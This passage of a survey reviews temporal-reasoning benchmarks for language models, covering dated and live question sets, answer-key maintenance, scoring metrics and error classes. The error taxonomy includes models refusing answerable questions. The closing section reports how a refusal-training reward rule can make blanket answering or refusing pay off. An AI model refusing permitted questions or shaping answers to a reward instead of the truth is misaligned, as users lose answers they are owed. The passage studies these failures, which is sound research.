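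The question date mostly helped with search. For recent questions, the median time between the retrieved article and the right one fell from 1,101 days to 41 when the system could see dates. The share of questions with the right article among the first 20 results rose from 43% to 57%. Past questions showed no improvement, and Liška and colleagues suspect that the system confused the date of asking with the time in the question. It also tended to find articles from the right months but one year too early.

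### Conversations with dated sessions

In a stored conversation, a relative phrase can occur in the text as well as in the question, and the two have different anchors. Suppose a user tells an assistant on 10 March, "I quit my job yesterday", and asks on 20 June, "When did I quit?" The model has to count back from the date of the March session to get 9 March, and it doesn't need the question date. If the user asks "How many weeks ago did I quit?", the model needs both dates. In the notation for Lauriola's function α, u is the session date for a phrase in the conversation and the query timestamp for a phrase in the question.

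RUMBA tests reasoning about time with 85 long conversations in Russian, 1,543 questions, and an English translation. Real people wrote the users' side. Every session and question has a date, whereas only two of the four conversation benchmarks that Shevtsova and colleagues compare have dated questions. The model's instructions include a rule to convert phrases like "last year" into specific dates, counting from the timestamp of the stored message.

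The researchers tagged each question that involves time by how the conversation expressed that time. The tag is "explicit" if the text names a date, month or year and "implicit" if it uses words like "yesterday" or "2 days ago". They then compared accuracy on the two groups. The first row below covers seven models that received the whole conversation in the prompt, and the second covers systems that stored notes about the conversation and retrieved ten of them per question.

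| Type of system | Explicit minus implicit, Russian | Explicit minus implicit, English |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 30.0 points | 29.9 points |
| Notes retrieved from a memory store | 19.0 points | 21.7 points |

The models in the first row had all the relevant text, so a failure to find it in storage can't explain the 30-point difference. They may still have overlooked a sentence, since the conversations average about 340,000 characters. The implicit questions may also be harder for other reasons, because the two groups contain different questions and nobody rewrote the same conversation with "yesterday" in one version and "9 March" in the other. The confidence interval for the Russian figure runs from 22 to 38 points. Even the lower end is several times the gap between timeless and time-related questions in general, which was about 6 points for these models.

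The average also combines models that performed very differently. Overall accuracy on the Russian questions ranged from 48% for Llama 4 Maverick to 84% for GPT-5.4, and a model with 84% accuracy has less room for a 30-point gap on many questions. The gap is probably smaller for the stronger models released since.

A memory system has an additional reason to resolve phrases such as "tomorrow" early. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives each session a "temporal anchor", the date and time used to interpret such phrases. The model reads one session at a time, writes entries for its memory, and later answers questions from those entries. If it stores "the user has an interview tomorrow" without the session date, the entry no longer identifies the day of the interview. Twenty models averaged about 91% when given the correct entries and about 50% when they had to write and retrieve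 their own. Most of that drop is unrelated to dates, because the models failed to record most of the information at all. The study does not separately measure the effect of unresolved phrases.

### Rules that amend earlier rules

Laws and tax rules change through dated amendments, and the older version stays correct for its own period. Sobhani and colleagues' test, TIDE, has 3,050 questions of eight kinds, based on 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. In one kind, the question includes a date and the model has to give the rule in force then. In another, which they call relative-time questions, the model receives a starting date and an offset such as "three years later", and has to work out the target date before looking for the rule.

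For example, rules of 9 June 2011 set the passengers' baggage allowance at 65 kg, and an amendment of 3 June 2025 cut it to 36 kg. If a question's anchor date is 9 June 2011, the answer is 65 kg for "thirteen years later" and 36 kg for "fourteen years later". The target date doesn't appear in the question, so a keyword search won't find it.

The next table shows the percentage of fully correct answers. "Documents supplied" means that the prompt contained the documents the question was written from.

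| Model | Stated date, documents supplied | Anchor and offset, documents supplied | Anchor and offset, retrieved clauses | Anchor and offset, memory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 | 32.4 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 68.0 | 48.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.5 | 49.6 | 27.5 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62.0 | 49.6 | 28.1 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4 | 45.0 | 27.8 | 8.1 |
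| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.6 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 62.4 | 48.9 | 26.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.8 | 49.3 | 21.9 | 4.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 52.2 | 36.4 | 18.9 | 5.2 |

Eight of the nine models scored 11 to 21 points lower with an anchor and an offset than with a stated date, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4 points higher. The two columns use different questions, so the difference isn't purely due to the date arithmetic, but its size and consistency suggest that working out the date is part of the difficulty.

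Three language models judge the date and the content of each answer separately, which gives some idea of where the errors come from. For a question with one reference date, an answer with the wrong date scores zero, one with the right date but the wrong content scores half, and only one with both right counts as fully correct. The required precision depends on the offset: a full date for offsets up to three months, the month and year for longer offsets in months, and the year alone for offsets in years. A question about "13 years ago" therefore doesn't require an exact date.

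If we treat every question as having a single reference date, we can use the half marks to roughly split the results by type of error. With the documents supplied, GPT-5.2 was fully right on 60% of the relative-time questions, had the right date but the wrong rule on about 18%, and had the wrong date on about 23%. From memory alone, the three shares were about 11%, 41% and 48%. Adding three years to a date doesn't require any documents, so arithmetic slips can't be why so many dates were wrong without them. Answers also had to give the date on which a rule took effect, which a model without the text may not know, so the date score measures some knowledge as well as calculation.

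Another 116 questions included a false statement about which version applies. No model answered more than 28% of them correctly, even with the correct documents in the prompt. A date in the question evidently does not stop a model from being misled by an outdated claim stated confidently beside it.

The documents come from one field of law, mix Bangla and English, and mostly use two calendars, so the scores may understate how well the models handle ordinary English text. None of the nine models is among the strongest of late 2026.

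### Using a date and reasoning from it

According to *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), these tests require a model not only to recall facts but also to use the year to choose among answers that are right in different years. A model uses the date if its answers change when the correct ones do, so a tester needs to ask the same question with dates before and after the correct answer changes. TempLAMA and SituatedQA contain such pairs. StreamingQA isn't built around them, and Liška and colleagues leave conflicts between old and updated answers to future work. A good score on StreamingQA therefore shows that a system can answer questions about dated news, but not that it would have changed its answer for another date.

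A model that gets both sides right has used the date but may not have reasoned about it. The model with the year prefix, for example, was trained on 2012 news prefixed with "year: 2012", and some of that news presumably mentioned Ronaldo playing for Real Madrid. It could store this separately from what it learned from text prefixed with "year: 2018", the year he moved to Juventus, and answer correctly for each year without representing that 2012 comes before 2018. A large model today has been trained on so many dated match reports and career tables that it could do the same without a prefix.

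Dates from the middle of an interval make it harder for a model to answer by copying, because the page in the prompt may not contain the year. They do less to stop it from answering from memory, since the training data probably includes text from that year too. Using less famous people and facts makes the test stricter, and using invented facts makes it stricter still, because no model can have memorized them.

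Testers can also word the same date differently. A model that works from dates should give the same answer for "in 2012" and "two years before 2014", while a model that has stored an answer under "2012" may fail on the second phrase. Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Temporal Referential Consistency*, tested open and proprietary models in English, French and Romanian and found that they were not consistent enough. Inconsistent answers are good evidence that a model is too sensitive to how a date is worded, but consistent answers are weaker evidence of reasoning, because the model may have memorized the fact in several wordings.

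A date on the question also doesn't show how old the evidence is. Oh and colleagues therefore track three dates: the date the question asks about, the date of the page version in the prompt, and the date someone collected that version. For example, if someone downloads the September 2024 version of Harris's Wikipedia page in December 2026, the text still has him in Columbus. A model that sees only the download date could take the page as current and answer "Columbus" to a question from December 2026, even if it handles the question's date correctly.

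## Tests that ask for the answer as of today

In the tests described so far, each question keeps its date, so its reference answer never changes. Other benchmarks ask about the present, so the query timestamp is the day the tester runs the test. The reference answer is A(q, today), which needs regular updating. Benchmark makers publish new questions, update the answers to old ones, or store a query or program that looks up the answer when the test runs.

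### A news quiz every Saturday

*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) posted about 30 multiple-choice questions every Saturday at 3 am GMT, taken from news quizzes published by CNN, USA Today and The Week, along with articles from a Google search for each question. Other teams could submit answers until the next Saturday. Many of the questions contain "this week", which makes them present-anchored, but each refers to one particular week, so its answer doesn't need updating.

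From June 2022 to June 2023, the best baseline, GPT-3 given Google search results, answered 66.5% of 1,470 questions correctly. GPT-3 without search scored 44.9%. The researchers, using Google, scored 96.7% on a sample of 300 questions.

Most of the errors came from the search. One question in July 2022 was which head of state had announced his resignation that week. The reference answer was Boris Johnson, although he was head of government. The search returned only articles from 2021 and earlier, and GPT-3 answered "Andrew Cuomo", the governor of New York who had resigned the year before. The prompt gave the date of every article, but GPT-3 still used one that was eleven months old.

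When the prompt included articles, adding dates to both the question and the articles raised GPT-3's score from 65.9% to 69.3%, a gain of only about six questions out of 180. Exact match on free-text answers was 28.7% either way. Without articles, adding the question's date lowered the score from 45.8% to 39.7%, perhaps because GPT-3's training data contained little text with such a recent date.

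GPT-3's score also depended on when the search was run. It held steady or improved for about a day after the questions appeared, then fell substantially because later searches returned articles from the wrong period. Kasai and colleagues therefore allow late comparisons only if a system uses nothing newer than the original submission window. A tester can't remove later news from a model trained after that window, even by limiting its search engine to old pages.

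The released questions end on 12 January 2024. *OKBench* (2025), which automatically creates new tests on demand, lists reliance on outside quiz sites and their weekly schedule as limits of the design.

### Six hundred questions with answers updated by hand

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, kept their questions and updated the answers. Their benchmark, FreshQA, has 600 questions written by people, of which 500 form the test set, with 125 of each kind:

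| Kind | How often the answer changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? |
| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? |
| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently? |
| False-premise | The question assumes something untrue | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? |

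(Djokovic was not allowed to play in that tournament.) Only half of the test set concerns facts that change. The researchers excluded questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, and recorded for each remaining question the date when somebody should next check the answer. A question's category can also change. For example, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" has a false premise while he is unmarried, but would become fast-changing if he married again.

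The Spiel des Jahres, a German board game prize, shows why an answer key needs a date. The paper's answer is Dorfromantik, which won in July 2023. But Vu and colleagues tested their models on 26 April 2023, when the right answer was Cascadia, the 2022 winner.

Each response received two scores. The lenient score, Relaxed, counts a response as right if its main answer is right, even if it includes minor false or outdated details. Strict gives no credit if any claim in the response is false or out of date. For example, a response that names the right game but the wrong designer passes Relaxed and fails Strict. A response that warns that its information dates from September 2021 passes Strict only if the fact has evidently not changed since. The gap between the two scores roughly measures how much false or outdated material accompanies correct answers.

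Two of the researchers independently scored 100 responses and agreed on 99% under Relaxed scoring and 96% under Strict scoring. A language model prompted with examples matched human scores about as often, so later testers can automate this step.

### FreshPrompt: search results in date order

Vu and colleagues also proposed a way of giving search results to a model, called FreshPrompt:

1. The software sends the question, word for word, to Google.
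2. It collects ordinary results, the answer box, related questions and answers from question-and-answer sites.
3. It rewrites each result in one format, with its source, date, title, a short extract and the highlighted words.
4. It sorts the results from oldest to newest and keeps the newest ones (ten for GPT-4).
5. It builds a prompt with five worked examples, then the sorted results, then the question.

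The newest results therefore come right before the question. Vu and colleagues chose this order because earlier research suggested that models pay more attention to text near the end of a prompt. The Strict scores from April 2023, now of historical interest only, were:

| System | All | Fast | Slow | Never | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search alone | 39.6 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 68.3 | 11.3 |
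| GPT-4 | 28.6 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 64.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 75.6 | 59.2 | 77.6 | 94.4 | 71.0 |

The gap between Relaxed and Strict fell from 17.8 points to 2.2, so GPT-4 also made fewer false or outdated claims.

Little of this improvement came from the date order. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the text extracts, it scored 74.8% with the extracts in date order, 74.0% in Google's order and 72.4% in random order. The difference between date order and Google's order was four questions out of 500. The number of results mattered far more. The score rose from 61.4% with one result to 77.6% with fifteen.

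FreshPrompt suits FreshQA because the reference time in FreshQA is always the present. For a question about 2019, FreshPrompt would put the least relevant results closest to the question and might discard the right ones as too old.

### PAT-Questions: answers from a stored query

Updating answers by hand limits the size of a test. Meem, Rashid and colleagues (2024) built *PAT-Questions*, a set of 6,172 present-anchored questions whose answers a program can refresh. They started from TempReason, an older set whose templates come from Wikidata facts and whose questions give explicit dates or name predecessors.

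The templates were changed to refer to the present. "Which team did Cristiano Ronaldo play for in 2021?" became "Which team does Cristiano Ronaldo play for currently?", and "before Real Madrid" became "before the current team". Each question has a stored query in SPARQL, the language used to search Wikidata. The query contains the identifiers of the person and the relation but no answer, so running it again returns whatever Wikidata lists at that time.

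To add a second hop, the researchers looked for attributes that the answers have in common. Teams have home venues and head coaches, for example, so one question is "Who is the head coach of the team that Cristiano Ronaldo plays for currently?" Both the team and its coach can change. The second hop always refers to the present, even if the first doesn't. The coach of "the team he played for before the current team" therefore means that team's coach today, though the wording could also mean the coach he played under.

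The finished set has 2,882 single-hop and 3,290 two-hop questions. About half of them (3,113) ask about the holder before the current one, so a model that always repeats the latest fact gets them wrong.

The researchers then made one set of answers for December 2021 and one for December 2023. By the end of each month, Ronaldo's answers were:

| Question | December 2021 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
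| Current team | Manchester United | Al Nassr |
| Team before the current team | Juventus | Manchester United |

The 2021 set may contain an error. Meem and colleagues write that they kept only facts with an end date no later than December 2021. Taken literally, this excludes Manchester United, which Ronaldo left in 2022, and makes Juventus his "current" team. The correct condition is start ≤ t < end, as in the definition of A(q, t). The description may be imprecise, since they checked 1,000 answers by hand and would probably have noticed such errors.

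The next table gives exact match scores in percent. Despite the name, a response counts as a match if it contains the answer or any alias listed in Wikidata.

| Model | One hop, 2021 | One hop, 2023 | Two hops, 2021 | Two hops, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 7.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.5 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
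| GPT-3.5 | 13.6 | 11.7 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| GPT-3.5 with search | – | 15.5 | – | 7.6 |

For the 2021 answers, the open models' prompts began with an instruction to assume it was December 2021. Removing this instruction lowered Mistral's one-hop score from 10.5% to 8.6% but Llama's only from 10.0% to 9.8%. The search step was also weak, with a top-five passage recall of only 19% for one-hop questions.

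When GPT-3.5 was given pages retrieved in January 2024, its one-hop answers matched the December 2023 key 15.5% of the time and the December 2021 key 14.8% of the time. The scores are close partly because many answers were the same on both dates. Questions with unchanged answers can't show whether a system uses the date, so testers should score the others separately.

### Questions made from edits

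*DynaQuest* (Lin, Li and Ng, 2025) uses only facts that have just changed. Twice a month, its software compares old and new versions of the information boxes on about two million English Wikipedia pages. Between 1 and 15 September 2024, for example, the entry for France's prime minister changed from Gabriel Attal to Michel Barnier. The software fills in a question template for each change, and a language model removes edits that only correct spelling or rename something. A question is "Updated" if the box had an earlier value and "New" if the whole entry is new. Each of the four periods from mid-August to mid-October 2024 produced between 4,522 and 7,547 questions.

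A stale answer is always wrong on an "Updated" question, whereas in TempLAMA it still counts as correct for years if the fact is long-lasting. Without search, GPT-4o matched the reference answer 9% to 11% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 4% to 5% without search and 48% to 52% with five full web pages in the prompt. A later experiment that changes only the dates in a prompt reuses DynaQuest pages.

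Other benchmarks use edits too, but keep the old answers. *HoH* (2025) compares monthly copies of Wikipedia and marks each replaced answer as outdated, so every question accumulates a sequence of answers. *DailyQA* (Cheng and Dou, 2025) uses Wikipedia's revision logs to add questions weekly and provide the answer for any given date. With these histories, a tester can pair an old date with the answer for that date, as in the two-date test for Harris, and still add new facts regularly.

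*LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares copies of Wikidata and uses the same procedure for two periods, September to December 2021 and May to August 2025, with 300 questions each. Qwen2.5-14B scored 20.9% on the 2021 questions from memory and 7.0% on the 2025 ones. With search, it scored 52.8% and 26.6%. Search added 32 points for the older facts and 20 for the newer ones, so the paper's conclusion that search helps more with new facts holds only for relative improvement. Missing training knowledge is therefore not the only problem, since search engines also have fewer pages about people and events that have only just become notable.

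### Programs that look up the answer

Some facts change too quickly for a benchmark that updates twice a month. In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) store a small program with each of about 320 Chinese questions. When the test runs, the program calculates the dates meant by phrases like "tomorrow" or "the past 3 days", opens the official website and extracts the answer.

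One question is whether Beijing's National Centre for the Performing Arts has any performances tomorrow. The program for that question returned none when the researchers ran it on 31 October 2025, and three a day later. A coding agent wrote the programs and people checked them, which cut the human work per question from about four hours to three minutes. About 5% of the programs needed repair during the six test days because websites had changed.

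*LiveSearch* (2026) does the same for finance, with programs that read a professional data source the tested models can't see. Of 153 questions fixed in August 2026, only about 110 return an answer on any given day, so the set of questions can vary as well as the answers.

### How current models with search do

Scores on easy news questions are now high. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 150 new questions a day to six chatbots for 14 days. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly on average, and the best scored about 95%. GPT-5 got about one question in seven wrong, and Gemini 3 Flash about one in 22. The paper compares this with RealTime QA, where the best systems scored roughly 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s in 2024. Models have clearly improved, but the two tests use different questions, so the scores don't measure by how much.

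Results are much worse when the answer is on a single page that changes often. From 10 to 15 January 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eight models with the current time in the system prompt. The best, Doubao-Seed-1.8, averaged 46.5%, followed by GLM-4.7 (45.2%), Claude 4.5 (43.0%) and GPT-5.2 (41.0%).

All eight used the same generic search and page-reading tools, which may have limited the performance of some. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) compared search providers on the 500 FreshQA questions, and each of its five models was most accurate with its own built-in search. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

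Zhou and colleagues attribute about 20% of the errors to dates, including what they call temporal confusion. In one case, the question says that an institute opened in some city on 28 October 2025 and asks which exhibitions start "this month" at that city's museum. The agent correctly identified the city as Shenzhen but searched for exhibitions in October 2025, although it was January 2026. It had taken "this month" from a date in its search results instead of the query timestamp.

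Qwen3-235B, a weaker model, improved from 16.0% to 30.6% with three rounds of prompt changes. The last change, which told it to keep dates found in documents separate from today's date, added 2.4 points.

There is weaker evidence for another claim, by Zhou and colleagues, that temporal confusion explains why questions needing one extra step were often harder than questions needing several. When they added a warning about dates to the prompt on 20 January, one-step questions scored higher than multi-step ones (40.4% against 37.3%). But one-step questions had already scored 40.2% on 15 January without the warning. The order reversed because the multi-step score fell from 44.1%, and their explanation gives no reason to expect that drop.

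### A score needs its run date

Let S(m, d) be the score of model m on run date d. Two published scores from different days differ by

S(m₁, d₁) − S(m₂, d₂) = [S(m₁, d₁) − S(m₁, d₂)] + [S(m₁, d₂) − S(m₂, d₂)]

Only the bracket on the right compares the models. The other is the change in one model's score between the two days, and it can be large. Here are two models from the test of Zhou and colleagues:

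| Run date (2026) | Claude 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 42.9 | 30.1 |
| 11 January | 43.4 | 41.6 |
| 12 January | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| 13 January | 42.2 | 34.4 |
| 14 January | 40.7 | 34.2 |
| 15 January | 40.9 | 36.3 |

Claude scored higher than DeepSeek on all six days, but comparing DeepSeek's score from 11 January with Claude's from 15 January would make DeepSeek look slightly better. DeepSeek's score rose 11.5 points in one day with no change to the model. The researchers think this depended on whether the search engine's summaries happened to include the answer.

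Testers can avoid the problem by running every model on the same day, as Vu and colleagues did, and publishing the date and the version of the answers. They can also rerun the older model if it is still available. Otherwise they need a fixed date, which they can set with year stamps like those of Hu and colleagues. These turn live questions from FreshQA back into dated ones.

### Answer keys that lag behind events

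Automatically updated answers can still be out of date if their source is. Meem and colleagues planned to refresh their answers every three months and warn that Wikidata itself can be late. Suppose a tester had refreshed the answers on 3 July 2025, two days after Boston signed Harris, and nobody had yet edited his Wikidata entry. The answer key would still give Columbus, and a system that correctly answered Boston would be marked wrong. Outdated keys cause the same error in static benchmarks, where the delay is years instead of days.

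Vu and colleagues acknowledge that FreshQA's answers can also go out of date between updates. They advise testers to use the newest version as soon as possible after its release.

Tests of new facts also include old ones when edits are made late. The sets described in *DynaQuest* cover edits made from August to October 2024, but one example question is about Syria's Gini index, a measure of inequality, for 2022. A model could have learned such a fact in training, which probably explains some of GPT-4o's correct answers without search.

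### Gains from a later training cutoff

A new model can score higher on a live test because its training data is more recent. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) measured this by turning off search. Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of FreshQA's questions correctly from memory, but only 20.5% of the paper's own questions about recent news. Many of FreshQA's answers never change, and its questions and answers have been public since 2023, so they may also be in the training data.

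The effect also appears within one model. *NeoQA* (2025) reports a test of GPT-4 Turbo, which has a training cutoff of December 2023, on 2,208 news-quiz questions from June 2022 to September 2024. Accuracy fell as the questions became more recent. Harder quizzes could explain some of the decline, but every model tested showed the same trend, which suggests that their knowledge became less useful.

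A tester can estimate this effect by running each model with and without search on the same day. If a new model scores 15 points higher than the old one both with and without search, the improvement probably comes from what it learned in training. If only the score with search improves, the new model is better at finding or reading pages. Neither result shows that the model uses the query timestamp, since repeating the newest fact is usually enough when the reference time is today.

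## How answers are scored and errors classified

A model that repeats the newest fact can get the same score on a live test as a model that uses the timestamp. The two make different mistakes on older dates, so a tester can often tell them apart by recording the kind of mistake as well as the score.

### Six kinds of error

The examples use Jordan Harris, who moved from Montreal to Columbus on 19 August 2024 and to Boston on 1 July 2025.

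| Error | Question date | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stale answer | 16 July 2025 | "Columbus", his team until two weeks before |
| Anachronistic answer | 1 September 2024 | "Boston", which he joined ten months later |
| Wrong side of a boundary date | 18 August 2024 | "Columbus", one day before the trade |
| Right answer, wrong date in the explanation | 16 July 2025 | "Boston, since October 2024" |
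| Unresolved relative expression | 10 March 2026, asking about "two years ago" | "Boston", his team on the day of asking |
| Needless refusal | 1 September 2024, with the trade announcement in the prompt | "I can't tell which team he plays for" |

One answer can belong to several classes, and errors in the same class can have different causes. "Columbus" for 18 August 2024 is anachronistic by a day, and "Boston" for March 2024 is anachronistic by sixteen months. In the first case the model probably knows about the move but has its date slightly wrong, while in the second it may never have worked out that the question was about 2024.

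Answer keys contain boundary errors too. *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) has 916 questions about amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law, each at a stated date. Checks made before any model was run found date errors three times in a set thought to be final. In the first round, 24 questions had dates before the value in the answer key applied.

In one example of an unresolved expression, Kim and colleagues asked a model which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. No term ended then, but the model answered Bill Clinton, who left office on 20 January 2001, probably because it matched the date in the question without subtracting six months. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TIME*, found a similar weakness with times defined by events. On human-checked questions from Wikidata, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78% with explicit years and 58% with relative references,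 such as a question about where somebody worked closest in time to a given event.

### Exact match, F1 and accepted aliases

Exact match normalizes the model's answer and the reference answer, usually by lower-casing them and removing punctuation and articles, and gives a point if the results are identical. "The Bruins" and "Boston" both name the right club, so testers attach a list of accepted aliases to each reference answer. The program used in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tries to match the whole name, then its significant words, the last name, a single word and finally a place name. If the result is ambiguous, it records no match.

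F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Word-overlap F1 works badly for names and dates. Suppose the question asks for the US president in 1991, the reference is "George H. W. Bush" and the model answers "George W. Bush". All three words of the answer are in the reference, so precision is 1, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.86. The answer gets most of the credit even though George W. Bush didn't take office until 2001. Similarly, "1 July 2024" scores 0.67 against "1 July 2025".

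Exact match can also be too strict. Wei and colleagues use it for a task in which the model puts eight events in order, so an answer with one swapped pair gets no credit. DeepSeek-V3 scored 10% on that task, but this figure doesn't show whether its wrong orderings were nearly right or far off.

### Scoring against earlier and later answers

To label a miss, a tester needs the fact's history as well as the reference answer. In the A(q, t) notation, an answer m is

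- correct if it is in A(q, t);
- stale if it is not in A(q, t) but is in A(q, s) for some earlier time s;
- anachronistic if it is not in A(q, t) but is in A(q, s) for some later time s;
- unmatched if it is in none of these sets.

The simplest scoring method uses two reference answers, an earlier one and a later one. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) describes a test with 130 questions about current values. When the prompt contained only current facts, accuracy was 95.4% and 0.8% of answers were stale. When the prompt gave the history in the form "was A; is now B", accuracy fell to 84.6% and 14.6% of answers were stale. So 19 of the 20 misses repeated a value that the prompt had just described as out of date, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

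Models that answer from memory make different mistakes. Nicolaysen compared each answer with the dated history of its legal provision. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered 46.7% of the 880 questions that remained after faulty items were excluded. Another 6.5% of its answers were values from an earlier period, and 5.6% were values that applied only later. Most of its errors, 359 answers, were numbers that matched nothing in the recorded history and may never have been law. The model mostly didn't know the figure, so better handling of dates would have fixed only some of its errors.

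The stale rate also depends on how many earlier values count as stale. Nicolaysen tested whether models give more outdated answers for values that took effect after their training cutoff. In a second run with eight models, the difference was 17.8 percentage points. But when a provision has ten earlier values, a wrong guess that matches any of them counts as stale. When only the most recent different value counted, the difference fell to 3.9 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 12.7, and Nicolaysen does not regard the effect as robust. Testers who report a stale rate should therefore say which earlier answers they count as stale.

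Some answers can't be clearly classified. In 234 of the 880 legal questions, an earlier value was the same as the current one, so a model using outdated information could still be marked right. Naming Donald Trump as the US president in 2022 is both stale and anachronistic, because he held office before and after that year.

Elbadry and colleagues also compare the answer with the model's training cutoff. In their example, A coached a team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C since then, and the question is asked in 2026. If a model with a 2022 cutoff answers B, they call the error "obsolete-current", because B is the newest answer it could have learned. If it answers A, they call the error "stale recall", because A was already out of date when training ended. Search should fix the first kind of error, while the second suggests that the model also recalls its own training data poorly.

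They call an error an "anachronism" when the model names a former holder although the fact has not changed since the cutoff, so their anachronism counts do not measure answers from the future. For facts that did change, 355 of Llama 2 7B's 1,219 classified errors (29%) matched a former holder, compared with 127 of 262 (48%) for Gemma 2 9B. The rest matched nobody on the timeline, though some may be real holders that Wikidata omits.

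Comparing stale rates is most informative when the evidence stays the same. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) measures how often a model gives the old answer while a document is still valid and how often it does so after something newer has superseded it. A model that takes dates into account should give the old answer often in the first case and rarely in the second.

### TDBench and time accuracy

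The benchmark by Kim and colleagues, TDBench, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It also scores the dates in a model's explanation. For a question q, let f(q) be the set of dates that the answer depends on. Time accuracy is

T(q) = (dates in f(q) that the response states correctly) / (number of dates in f(q))

For example, TDBench asks which Brazilian president's term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The answer depends on the end date of the term, so the response should name Michel Temer and give 1 January 2019. A question about a current officeholder depends only on the start date. If a question needs both dates and the response gets only one right, T is 50%.

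The researchers report answer accuracy (A), time accuracy (T) and a combined score (AT), which counts only responses with the right answer and every required date. The table gives average percentages for eight models on questions about the current state of affairs.

| Source of the facts | A | AT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 56.9 | 35.2 | 21.7 |
| Same-sex marriage laws | 83.5 | 40.7 | 42.8 |
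| Carbon taxes | 48.2 | 23.1 | 25.1 |
| UNESCO heritage | 60.7 | 28.6 | 32.1 |
| Netflix remakes | 28.6 | 22.4 | 6.2 |

The gap between answer accuracy and the combined score is largest for the laws, where a typical answer is "legal" or "illegal" and a guess is often right. On those questions, Granite 3.1 8B had the highest answer accuracy of the eight models (90.1%) and the lowest combined score (28.6%). The choice of score also changed the ranking of stronger models. On Wikipedia facts, GPT-4o had higher answer accuracy than Llama 3.1 70B (73.9% vs. 64.6%) but a lower combined score (48.8% vs. 56.7%).

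A wrong date isn't always a reasoning error. One question asks whether Cheoyongmu, a Korean dance, is currently on UNESCO's heritage list. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that it is, but dated the listing to 2011 instead of 2009. Either year gives the same answer, so the error shows a gap in knowledge. In the Temer question, the end date determines the answer, so a wrong date is much better evidence of faulty reasoning. The instructions required a month and year, so a response that gave no date failed the combined score.

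A model can also score higher on dates than on answers. When the prompt contained the relevant database rows, GPT-4 stated the right dates for 82.9% of the single-answer questions but answered only 61.7% of them correctly.

A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the dates, because models write the same date in many ways. It was right on 91.1% of the responses that the researchers checked by hand. One mistake was failing to match "April 1993" with 28 April 1993. Its 9% error rate is too small to explain most of the gaps in the table, but it could matter for the Netflix questions.

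TDBench also generates event-anchored questions, and it does so by joining two tables:

1. One table lists each Olympic Games with its host country and dates. Another lists national leaders with their country, role and dates in office.
2. The software pairs rows that have the same country and overlapping dates. The 7th Winter Games, held in Italy in 1956, are paired with Giovanni Gronchi, president of Italy from 1955 to 1962.
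3. Since a country and a role have one holder at a time, a Games edition and a role normally determine one name.
4. GPT-4o turns the query into a question, such as "Who was the president of the host country for the 7th Winter Olympic Games?"

A harder version adds a step by naming the Games only by number, as in "the 24th Summer Olympics". On these questions, GPT-4o named the right leader 90.4% of the time and also gave the right dates 87.9% of the time. But when it got the first step right, it got the second wrong 26.3% of the time. So at most 73.7% of its responses had every step right, and at least one in six reached the right leader after a mistake.

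### Scoring a refusal

Some dated questions have no answer. For example, the actress Anna Karina divorced in 1965, but when asked who was married to her from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o answered "Pierre Fabre". In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to respond "No Answer" to such questions in TimeQA, the test by Chen and colleagues, and counted correct refusals, refusals of answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable ones.

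Training on example answers alone made the models overconfident. They made fewer needless refusals, but also fewer correct ones. The researchers then trained a model on worked reasoning before applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 43.4% exact match on the easy questions and 35.8% on the hard ones, ahead of GPT-4o's 40.0% and 30.0%. It also recognised unanswerable easy questions more often, but on the hard set it answered many more questions that had no answer.

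The ability did not carry over to other material. Before training, the Qwen model correctly refused 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in SQuAD v2, a reading test that is not about time, though it also refused 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easy questions, it refused 11 of the unanswerable questions.

The reward rule probably explains part of this. A correct refusal earned 1 point and a perfect answer earned 2, one for word overlap and one for exact match. Refusing an answerable question or answering an unanswerable one earned nothing. Suppose a model can't tell which questions are unanswerable. If u is the share of unanswerable questions and c is the model's chance of being right when an answer exists, always refusing earns an average of u points per question, while always answering earns about 2c(1 − u), ignoring partial credit for word overlap.

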